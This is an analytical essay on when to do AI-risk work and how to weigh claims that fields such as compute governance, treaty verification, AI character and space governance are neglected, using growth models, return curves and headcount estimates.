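In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord considered which kinds of work are better done early. The case for waiting, he argued, is that people see the distant future poorly. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safe, only to find that the danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. They could have achieved more by working later, when they knew what was needed.

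Starting early has other advantages. Correcting course is more valuable the sooner it happens, and a lasting improvement in skills or influence brings benefits for longer. Work that recruits other people can compound, and Ord thought that an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later on. Some research also has to be done in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord was least certain about the effect of sequencing, because the business examples he knew suggested delays of a couple of years at most.

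He roughly estimated that specific research done too early could easily have less than a tenth of the expected value it would have if done later, while work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value if done early. So he recommended spending the following decade mainly on growth, skills and direction, and leaving most of the specific research until afterwards. He allowed for some early research, partly because academics would not take a subject seriously, and donors would not fund it, if it stayed abstract for too long. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or become more likely to collapse.

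Ord's decade ended in 2024. In the surveys he relied on, the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median leading researcher gave even odds by 2050. On a much shorter timeline, recruits have less time to do enough work to justify the effort of recruiting them. Anyone who now expects AI that soon can also see more clearly what the research needs to cover. Both changes favour direct work, which may now be the better choice even for someone who fully accepts Ord's reasoning.

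In 2015, Cotton-Barratt added the complication that nobody knows when the risk will arrive. If AI comes late, many people will have had time to work on its safety, but if it comes soon, only those already at work can help. Under diminishing returns, an hour spent preparing for AI that comes soon therefore achieves more. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years, and collected rough estimates from colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute.

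| What he compared | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Probability of early arrival, relative to late | 0.22 |
| Relevance of work done now to the early case, relative to the late | 1.5 |
| Total work the late case will receive, relative to the early | 10 |
| Work already done on the late case, relative to the early | 3 |

If today's work doesn't affect how much others do, the value of preparing for early arrival, relative to late, is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10, or about 3.3. If a boost today raises all later work in proportion, only the work done so far matters, and the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or about 0.66. The two models therefore rank early and late preparation differently, even with the same beliefs about AI. Cotton-Barratt meant them to err in opposite directions and thought the truth lay between them. The individual estimates also varied widely. Those for total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, which is enough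 on its own to change the answer.

More recent writing has reopened the question. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* argues that people may be able to reduce the risk of an AI takeover more if AI takes longer to arrive, partly because they will have more time to expand their resources, as in the compounding model. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, concludes that no one can pin down when AI will arrive and that this uncertainty should shape the whole portfolio of work, which leaves room for some people to recruit while others do research that would be useful within a year or two.

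### When the first people achieve little

In *A cause can be too neglected*, Saulius Šimčikas (2020) came to doubt that the first few people in a field are by far the most valuable, as logarithmic returns imply. He was looking at almost untouched problems in animal welfare, such as the treatment of baitfish and of rodents fed to pet snakes, and had at first counted their neglect as an advantage. But the first people in a field have to build up its knowledge from nothing. They may need to start an organisation in which everyone is a beginner, then persuade donors to care about a problem they have never heard of. By contrast, a donor who wants to fund a suicide hotline can give money to people who already know how to run one.

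Earlier versions of the idea came up in the discussion of his post. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours had written that a charity's fifth employee can easily achieve more than its fourth, because a larger staff can specialise and some costs, such as legal registration, don't rise with size. The philosopher William MacAskill had said that if nobody had ever discussed AI and people suddenly realised how important it was, they would have no idea what to do about it. He thought returns follow an S-shaped curve, rising at first and diminishing later, and took this as a reason to concentrate on a few problems. Donny Feng made a similar case in 2026, using solar power as an example. Investors put a record $386 billion into renewables, mostly solar, in the first six months of 2025, yet solar still supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity.

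An S-shaped curve can reverse the main result. A simple one sets yearly output at

*n*² / (*n*² + *K*²),

where *K* is the number of people at which the field reaches half of its maximum output. Each new person adds more than the last until the field has about 0.58 × *K* people, and less after that. The table applies this curve to the field that starts at 15 and doubles every year. Its percentages compare four years' work with the same work in a field that stays at 15.

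| Returns rise until the field has | Starting now | After two years of retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No rise (logarithmic returns) | 47% | 12% |
| About 35 people | 98% | 39% |
| About 100 people | 246% | 232% |
| About 140 people | 292% | 351% |

If returns rise only until a field has 35 people, newcomers barely reduce the value of starting now, and delay still loses substantial value. If returns rise until about 100 people, roughly where 80,000 Hours thinks they may stop rising, the newcomers make each person's work more than twice as valuable, and spending two years retraining loses very little. If returns keep rising beyond that, the person who waits does better. Someone who thinks a field needs a lot of set-up work should therefore welcome expected newcomers and worry more about joining a field that never grows.

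One reader replied to Šimčikas that the usual framework already covers set-up costs, because a problem scores lower on tractability if the first dollars achieve little. Šimčikas accepted the algebra, but pointed out that in an empty field any increase in resources is infinite in percentage terms, so the framework doesn't work there. He was mainly addressing people who use it casually and treat an empty field as a good sign. The same reader suggested judging a field by how much someone is prepared to invest, since a large investment might get past the set-up costs where a small one would be wasted. That seems right, so a funder with $10 million and a graduate with one career can reasonably disagree about whether the same field is worth entering.

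Šimčikas called his own point a minor argument against entering new fields, because early work also reveals whether a field is promising. Another reason not to give it much weight is that somebody has to do the set-up work. A pioneer who spends two years explaining a problem to donors and training colleagues may have almost no output of her own while making everyone else's possible. Her direct contribution looks poor on the S-shaped curve, so nearly all her value depends on whether others follow.

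### Whether headcount is a useful guide at all

A small field is not necessarily a better place to work than a large one, even when returns diminish. Suppose one problem is twice as important as another and has 200 people working on it, while the other has 100. With logarithmic returns, one more person does the same amount of good in either field, since 2/200 of a unit equals 1/100. If the people already working are well informed and share a new entrant's aims, they will have divided themselves between fields in roughly this way, and she can't use headcounts to work out where she is needed. Fields with nobody in them may then be the worst choices, since everyone has considered them and stayed away.

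People in AI governance rarely choose topics on such grounds. Export officials who want to stay ahead of China and lobbyists who want fewer rules don't choose topics by the risk of catastrophe, so their absence from a topic is weak evidence that it is hopeless. The objection is stronger for people in the narrow count, who share many aims, read the same forum and often talk to the same funder. If they have looked at a topic and left it, as some of Heim's predecessors did with compute, an entrant ought to find out why.

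*Against neglectedness*, an essay on 80,000 Hours' framework, attacks the use of headcounts from another side. Some problems, such as eliminating a disease or inventing cold fusion, yield almost nothing until someone supplies the last piece. If a solution takes a fixed amount of work, every hour of it is equally necessary, and the early hours are worth no more than the late ones. This is correct when people know how much work is needed. When they don't, diminishing returns come back. Cotton-Barratt models exactly such a problem, one that stays wholly unsolved until total effort reaches some unknown threshold between *x* and *y*. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely to contain the threshold, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is

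ln(*z*/*x*) / ln(*y*/*x*),

and the next unit of effort again adds an amount proportional to 1/*z*. He notes an exception that resembles a set-up cost. If a solution includes 1,000 units of routine work on top of the uncertain part, nobody can succeed before spending those 1,000, and the logarithmic rule fails below that point.

The essay's most practical complaint is that even a brief look at what a field needs is better evidence than its headcount. 80,000 Hours had argued against working on climate change partly because the American government spent about $8 billion a year on it, yet few entrepreneurs would avoid a market because it was attracting a lot of money. Someone with unusual skills may also achieve far more in a crowded field than in an empty one. 80,000 Hours replied that its framework does allow for personal fit, which can make up to a hundredfold difference between causes. A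 difference of that size would far exceed the fourfold loss from spending two years retraining for a field that doubles every year.

Another reader defended headcount, arguing that in a crowded field someone else would probably have done the same work. The essay's writer replied that this depends on how many people the field has relative to how many it needs. A field with a third of the people it needs has less risk of duplication than one with half, even if it employs far more people. But this reply requires judging how many people a field needs, which headcounts were supposed to make unnecessary.

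Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, traces the confusion to the use of proxies. Entrants want to know whether more resources would lead to more promising work, but that is hard to observe, so they look at something easier, such as how many people work on a problem or how much less society cares about it than they do. Oesterheld argues that either proxy has to be translated back into expected results, which is difficult because curves of diminishing returns differ in both scale and shape. Twenty people may be enough to crowd a small problem but too few to make a noticeable difference to a large one. He also thought that in most fields the first $10,000 or so probably goes to organising, setting priorities and funding projects that turn out to be poor choices.

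Someone who could start next month is better off examining a field directly than counting the people in it. This helps less if she needs two years to retrain, because she can examine only today's gaps, and other people are examining them too. She has to forecast which gaps will remain, so she needs some idea of how many people are coming and what they can do.

### Which curve fits the three fields

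Compute governance shows some signs of a slow start. Several people had looked into the subject before Heim without finishing anything. Within about two years of his first papers, a group small enough to fit in one classroom had produced a body of research that governments could draw on when they wrote their computing thresholds. This looks like the lower part of an S-shaped curve. But the American thresholds lasted only until the next president, and the chip controls might have come without the researchers, so events may explain the steep part of the curve better than the number of people does.

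Designing chips that enforce rules after sale is closer to Cotton-Barratt's single problem with an unknown threshold. Nobody has tested the harder designs at scale, and a partly secure chip may be worth very little. For this problem, the total amount of work matters more than when someone joins, so an engineer who needs two years to learn the subject may lose little by the delay.

The yearly model fits evaluations better, because each new AI model needs testing again. But its assumption about what limits output is more doubtful, since METR's staff have said that access to companies holds them back more than their own capacity does. If so, returns to extra evaluators diminish faster than logarithmically until companies or governments grant more access, and then jump. An evaluator who persuades one more developer to admit outsiders could be worth more than several who join others waiting for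 access.

Of the three fields, government institutes most clearly need groundwork before they can be useful. A handful of staff, however good, can't test a frontier model because their institute first needs computing power, security clearances and the trust of developers. Each of the first few dozen people to join an institute therefore probably adds more than the last, and a recruit who might add very little to a staff of three could add a great deal to a staff of 30. New institutes in other countries probably add less and less, since a tenth one that repeats Britain's tests adds little except independence.

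The shapes of these curves are guesses, and existing data can't confirm them. McAleese and others have estimated how many people work in some of these fields, but nobody has measured yearly output, the other axis of every curve. Counting papers or tests wouldn't be enough to measure it, because one rule adopted by a government may matter more than fifty reports.

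## How much weight a present claim of neglect deserves

In July 2026, the 80,000 Hours career page on AI hardware still put the number of people in compute governance at 10 to 20, an estimate from mid-2023. The page gives the estimate's date and recommends that readers also do their own research, because the need for more experts "could change rapidly". Researchers had told its author that the need was strong, but the author was less sure that it would still be strong in five years, more than three of which have now passed.

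The estimate that 400 people worked on existential risk from AI also stayed in use for a long time. EA Forum users were still asking about it in 2024. Without a newer count, the best available answer was to take the 2022 figure and add 28% a year, a growth rate from McAleese's model of technical research. Over three years, that method gives about 840 people, but McAleese's next count, in September 2025, was 1,100. The method was about right for technical research, predicting roughly 630 people where he counted 600. For governance, it predicts 210 people, but he counted 500, and only part of that gap comes from organisations he had left out in 2022.

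### Bringing an old count forward

If a field had *N* people when someone counted it, and has grown at a rate *g* for *t* years since, it now has

*N* × (1 + *g*)^*t*

people. From mid-2023 to December 2026 is about three and a half years, so the estimate for compute governance grows as follows.

| Growth a year | Multiplier over 3.5 years | People in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 25–50 |
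| 50% | 4.1 | 41–83 |
| 100% | 11.3 | 113–226 |

The lowest rate roughly matches the growth of the organisations that appear on both of McAleese's lists. The middle rate is a reasonable guess for AI governance as a whole between 2022 and 2025, and the highest would suit a booming field. Nobody has shown which rate fits compute governance.

The range from 25 to 226 is more informative than any single figure within it. Its geometric mean, 75, is calculated from the two ends and doesn't come from a count of people. Under logarithmic returns, one more person could be worth nine times as much in a field of 25 as in a field of 226. 80,000 Hours also thinks returns may still be rising below about a hundred people, which falls within the range. A newcomer therefore can't tell from the old count whether further arrivals would make her work more valuable or less.

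Most of this uncertainty comes from the growth rate. The original estimate was uncertain by a factor of two, while assuming 100% growth instead of 30% changes the answer by a factor of 4.5. A rough count from last month would therefore help much more than a better count of the people working in 2023.

### What to ask about a claim

Someone who reads that a field is neglected can usually find out a few things that matter more than the number itself.

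- When did someone make the count, and did it go beyond the people they knew?
- Is it a narrow count or a broad one?
- Does the claimant gain from recruits? Recruiters are often the people who know a field best, so this is a reason to look for a second source, not to dismiss the claim.
- Is a law, a budget or a shock about to bring people in?
- How long does it take to enter, and how many people will be there by then?
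- Could the field empty again? Projections normally assume growth, but the American testing institute has lost directors and staff.

Three recent claims of neglect show how much the answers can differ. One is about the people working out how to verify international agreements on AI. The other two are about AI character and space governance, which William MacAskill included among the neglected causes he recommended in late 2025.

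### Verifying international agreements on AI

Countries that agree to limit AI will want to know whether the others are complying. A government could promise that its data centres will only run existing models, then use them to train a stronger one. Verification means detecting such cheating without forcing anyone to reveal their models or data. The Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* describes a precedent from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to X-ray rail cars as they left Soviet missile factories. The scan measured a missile's diameter, which was enough to identify a banned type, but kept the rest of its design secret.

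*All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, which was online by April 2026, reports on a workshop in Berkeley where about 40 people mostly agreed on a first design for verifying how data centres use AI chips. The owner of a data centre declares what its chips are doing. An inspecting party checks the declaration with devices placed beside the chips, so two countries could use the design without either having to trust chips made by the other. The checking runs on a separate secure cluster, with tight limits on what data can leave it.

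#### How many people do this work

In 2024, the group that wrote *Verification methods for international AI agreements* knew of at least two other groups planning reports on the subject. In July 2025, the Oxford Martin School published *Verification for International AI Governance*, which has 27 authors. The account of the Berkeley workshop nevertheless described the field as "still tiny and bottlenecked by talent and funding".

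The closest thing to a current headcount is an estimate by Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, in the interview the Center for Humane Technology published on 18 June 2026. He said he had no rigorous total, but he was fairly sure he had dealt with basically everyone on the engineering side and put their number at "definitely less than 50".

This is a narrow count by one person of the people he knew. It probably overlaps heavily with the 40 people at the workshop, so the two figures are far from independent. The Oxford report had 27 authors, who worked on policy as well as technology, and the count leaves out most of them. Janet Egan, the other guest on the programme, was one of the 27. Fist also mentioned relevant research programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and many thousands of people who test whether chips resist tampering. Few of these people have a treaty in mind,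 but their work would be useful for one.

Most of the available descriptions come from people who want the field to grow. The workshop report ends with an appeal for engineers, founders, diplomats and funders. Amodo, a hardware firm that builds verification devices, wrote in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that "a whole field of research" now existed, but it also wanted many more teams to join. A few dozen engineers could look like a whole field to a firm that wants customers to take it seriously, and like a tiny one to somebody trying to recruit. Perrigo (2026), a journalist with less to gain from either description, wrote in August of "a small group of engineers" in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, which supports Fist's estimate only loosely.

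#### What may change the number

Less than six weeks after Fist's interview, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). Fortune (2026) explained that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies wanted a neutral way to verify that everyone was slowing down. A shock like this can quickly make a headcount obsolete. But the letter came with no funding, and no government seems to have paid for a large programme yet.

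The known philanthropic money is modest. Longview Philanthropy's *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)* set aside $2 million to $10 million. At a hypothetical $250,000 a year, that would pay one engineer for 8 to 40 years. The round also covered export controls and the protection of model weights.

The technology has not caught up with the interest either. In July 2025, Baker's *Verifying International Agreements on AI* concluded that its research problems needed "significant progress" before states could verify compliance with confidence. In December 2026, David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools still weren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and verification would allow them to reopen. David was not an expert and wrote the overview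 because there was a gap to fill. If a non-expert could still find such a gap four months after the letter, the field probably hadn't become crowded.

One part of the claim already needs checking again. In the spring, the workshop participants found that a community working on treaty verification was "essentially nonexistent" in mainland China. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) has since examined how the two countries might cooperate on verification. It is policy research, so it doesn't show that Chinese engineers are building anything, but the workshop's description may no longer hold for policy researchers.

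#### Who could enter in time, and who would stay

How long it takes to enter the field depends on the job. Fist explained that designers must fix a chip's design a year before production starts, and that the new chip then takes at least another year to make up most of the world's computing power. People at the leading companies were telling him to expect AI that could improve itself within 18 months. If they are right, anyone who starts on a new chip now is too late, and devices added to existing data centres matter more. Egan thought it would take well over a year to secure such devices against a hostile state. A working specialist in network hardware could start on that almost at once, whereas a student who needs two years of training would arrive after the period that most worried Fist.

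The field could also lose people. AMC Insights (2026) reports that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior machine-learning engineers at frontier companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The body that inspects chemical weapons also limits staff to seven years, which already drains its expertise. Arms control has usually recruited from fields with few private employers, but in AI, private companies would want to hire the same people.

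Commercial demand might keep some of them in the field. A company that rents out AI models could use the same methods to prove to customers that it is running the model they paid for. Without such customers, much would depend on whether governments negotiate, since donors may move on if they don't.

Fist's claim is fairly credible. It is dated, it covers a specified group of people, and a later outside description is consistent with it. An engineer with the right skills could reasonably act on it in December 2026, after a few calls to find out who has joined since June, but someone choosing a degree shouldn't rely on it.

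### AI character and space governance

In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (10 October 2025), MacAskill urged effective altruists to take up causes beyond the usual ones, including AI character and space governance. AGI means AI that can do almost any mental task as well as a person. AI character concerns how AI systems should behave across many situations, for example whether they should do little more than follow instructions or have good values of their own. Space governance concerns the rules for using and settling space, which could suddenly matter if advanced AI made large-scale expansion possible.

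MacAskill called these causes highly neglected. He said the supply of new people for many of them was "almost nonexistent", while AI safety had fellowships and some jobs with starting pay of about $1 million a year. But he gave no headcount for either cause, and nobody seems to have published a headcount or a budget since. The claim therefore rests on one informed person's impression at the time, with no figures to update.

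His post sets a rough target of 15% of people in the movement working mainly on causes outside its established list, rising to 30% or more, and names eleven such causes. In a hypothetical movement of 1,000 full-time workers, 15% spread evenly would put about 14 people on each cause. Even if everyone followed his advice, AI character and space governance might at first be no larger than compute governance was in 2023.

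MacAskill benefits if people believe him. 80,000 Hours introduced him in a 2026 interview as a senior research fellow at Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the transition to a world with superintelligent AI. Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* lists both causes among its priorities, and four days after his post, another post on the same forum argued for working at Forethought. But he was more candid about the drawbacks than recruiters usually are. He warned that few organisations in the new causes could take people on, and he expected most people to pursue other careers for now and switch when the causes were riper. He compared the situation to work on AI takeover or biological risk in about 2014. Eight years later, AI governance still had only about 100 people.

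One reader doubted that talented people should go into such areas even now. The reader argued that people good at abstract work with little feedback would often do more good in AI safety or governance, and that effective altruists overrate speculative philosophy because they enjoy it. The reader was more comfortable with people keeping these areas in mind and perhaps moving to them in three or four years. MacAskill expected most people to do roughly that, so the two disagree more about who should start now than about how neglected the areas are.

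#### Why the two causes may fill differently

Every company that releases an AI model has to decide how the model behaves, so an unknown number of employees already work on AI character, whatever they call it. A count of only outside researchers could be close to zero, while one that included these employees would be much higher. Insiders also control how the model turns out, so an outsider with a good argument still has to persuade a company to change it, much as evaluators depend on companies for access.

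The field of AI character could therefore fill quickly. If a scandal or a law made a model's personality a commercial problem, companies could hire for it within months from a large pool of people who already know the models. They could reassign those people just as quickly when the problem faded.

Space governance has nothing comparable to trigger hiring. Governments have had a treaty on outer space since 1967, and lawyers and diplomats work on satellites and debris, but probably few of them spend much time on what happens if AI soon makes distant space worth claiming. Nobody will sell a product this decade that depends on the answer, so I expect space governance to resemble the historical questions on GovAI's 2021 list, which a few scholars could study without building an institute.

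There are small signs that others have noticed it. In September 2026, the site menu on 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* listed space governance among six "emerging priorities". A separate list of core problems included extreme concentration of power, which overlaps with two more of MacAskill's causes. AI character was on neither list. A place in a careers menu may bring in some applicants, but it is weak evidence that jobs exist.

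Funding may grow before the workforce does. MacAskill noted that rising valuations of AI companies would give hundreds of people very large sums to donate, and expected billions of dollars in new donations. If even 0.1% of $2 billion went to space governance, that $2 million would support eight people for a year at the salary assumed above. This might double the field or multiply it several times over, but the size of the increase is unclear without knowing how many people already work in it.

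MacAskill assumed that a typical student in a university group is 20 and needs three years to start contributing meaningfully to AI safety, which would be 2028 at best. He saw this delay as a reason for students to consider the newer causes, since many of them would still matter after the main work on making AI safe had succeeded or failed. His argument about timing is sound, but it makes his remark about the current supply of people less relevant to those students. They need to know how many people will be working on those causes in 2028, and he expected attention to many of the causes to grow substantially.

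### Whether to discount every claim

The history of compute governance, evaluations and safety institutes suggests discounting any claim that a field is neglected, because such claims attract people to the field and often persist after the shortage ends. If returns are logarithmic and the field has grown at an annual rate *g* for the *t* years since the claim, one more person now adds 1/(1 + *g*)^*t* as much value as they would have then, so older claims deserve a larger discount.

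| Claim | Age in December 2026 | Value left at 30% growth a year | Value left if the field doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 people in compute governance | 3.5 years | 40% | 9% |
| MacAskill on AI character and space governance | 14 months | 74% | 45% |
| Fist on verification engineers | 5.5 months | 89% | 73% |

A person who needs two years to retrain should add those two years to the claim's age. In verification, that would leave 52% of the value at the lower growth rate and 18% at the higher one.

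These figures support discounting a present claim of neglect, but not by the same amount for everybody, since they range from 9% to 89% even before retraining. A single discount large enough to correct a three-year-old count would also discourage people from entering fields that never grew. Of the fourteen topics proposed in 2021 and 2022, only five have clearly filled.

Discounting claims of neglect can also keep a field empty. Heim and some of Barnes's potential applicants in effect discounted such claims without checking, and they were wrong. If every reader of Fist's interview assumes the July letter has brought in hundreds of engineers, nobody will apply and his figure will remain accurate.

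Another objection is that growth doesn't show a field has become large enough. Evaluations went from a few small teams to at least 100 people, but Irwin (2026), in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem*, reported in November that there weren't enough skilled people to staff the independent auditors that lawmakers want. A Massachusetts bill still under negotiation would require annual audits of whether companies follow their safety practices, and independent evaluations of catastrophic risk about every four months. Kevin Frazier, a law professor in Texas, said very few people could answer the technical and governance questions involved. He has an interest in saying so, because he teaches some of the skills that auditors need. But two members of Congress without that interest evidently also expect a shortage, since they are drafting a bill under which the government would do some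 of the auditing until there were enough independent auditors.

Verification shows how large such a gap can be. About 20 million AI chips exist, and Fist's group calculated that 10,000 inspections a year would give 90% confidence that they were all where they should be. The International Atomic Energy Agency makes about 3,000 inspections a year. To see why so few might be enough, suppose that each inspection checks one chip at random and that a fraction *p* of all chips has gone missing. The chance that every inspection fails to notice is

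(1 − *p*)^10,000.

This falls to 10% when *p* is about 0.023%, or 4,600 chips, well below the 16,000 needed for the six-month training run in the earlier example.

If a team of two could make 50 inspections a year, another invented figure, the job would take 400 inspectors. If verification grew tenfold from Fist's upper limit of 50 people, inspections would take 400 of the 500, leaving 100 to design devices, attack them and negotiate with other governments. Fist expected technology to replace many of the visits, because a chip, unlike uranium, can answer a signal over the internet, so far fewer inspectors might be needed. Even then, a headcount of 500 would be a poor reason to call the field full.

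Claims of neglect are easy to abuse because an advocate can always say that a field needs more people, so it helps to ask how many would be enough. Critics can dispute Fist's figure of 10,000 inspections, for example by asking whether each visit must check a single chip or could cover a whole building. McAleese's "few thousand" for AI safety is less precise, but it could still turn out to be wrong. MacAskill's claims about AI character and space governance include neither a current headcount nor a number that would be enough, so readers can give them less weight as they age but can't tell when they would stop being true.
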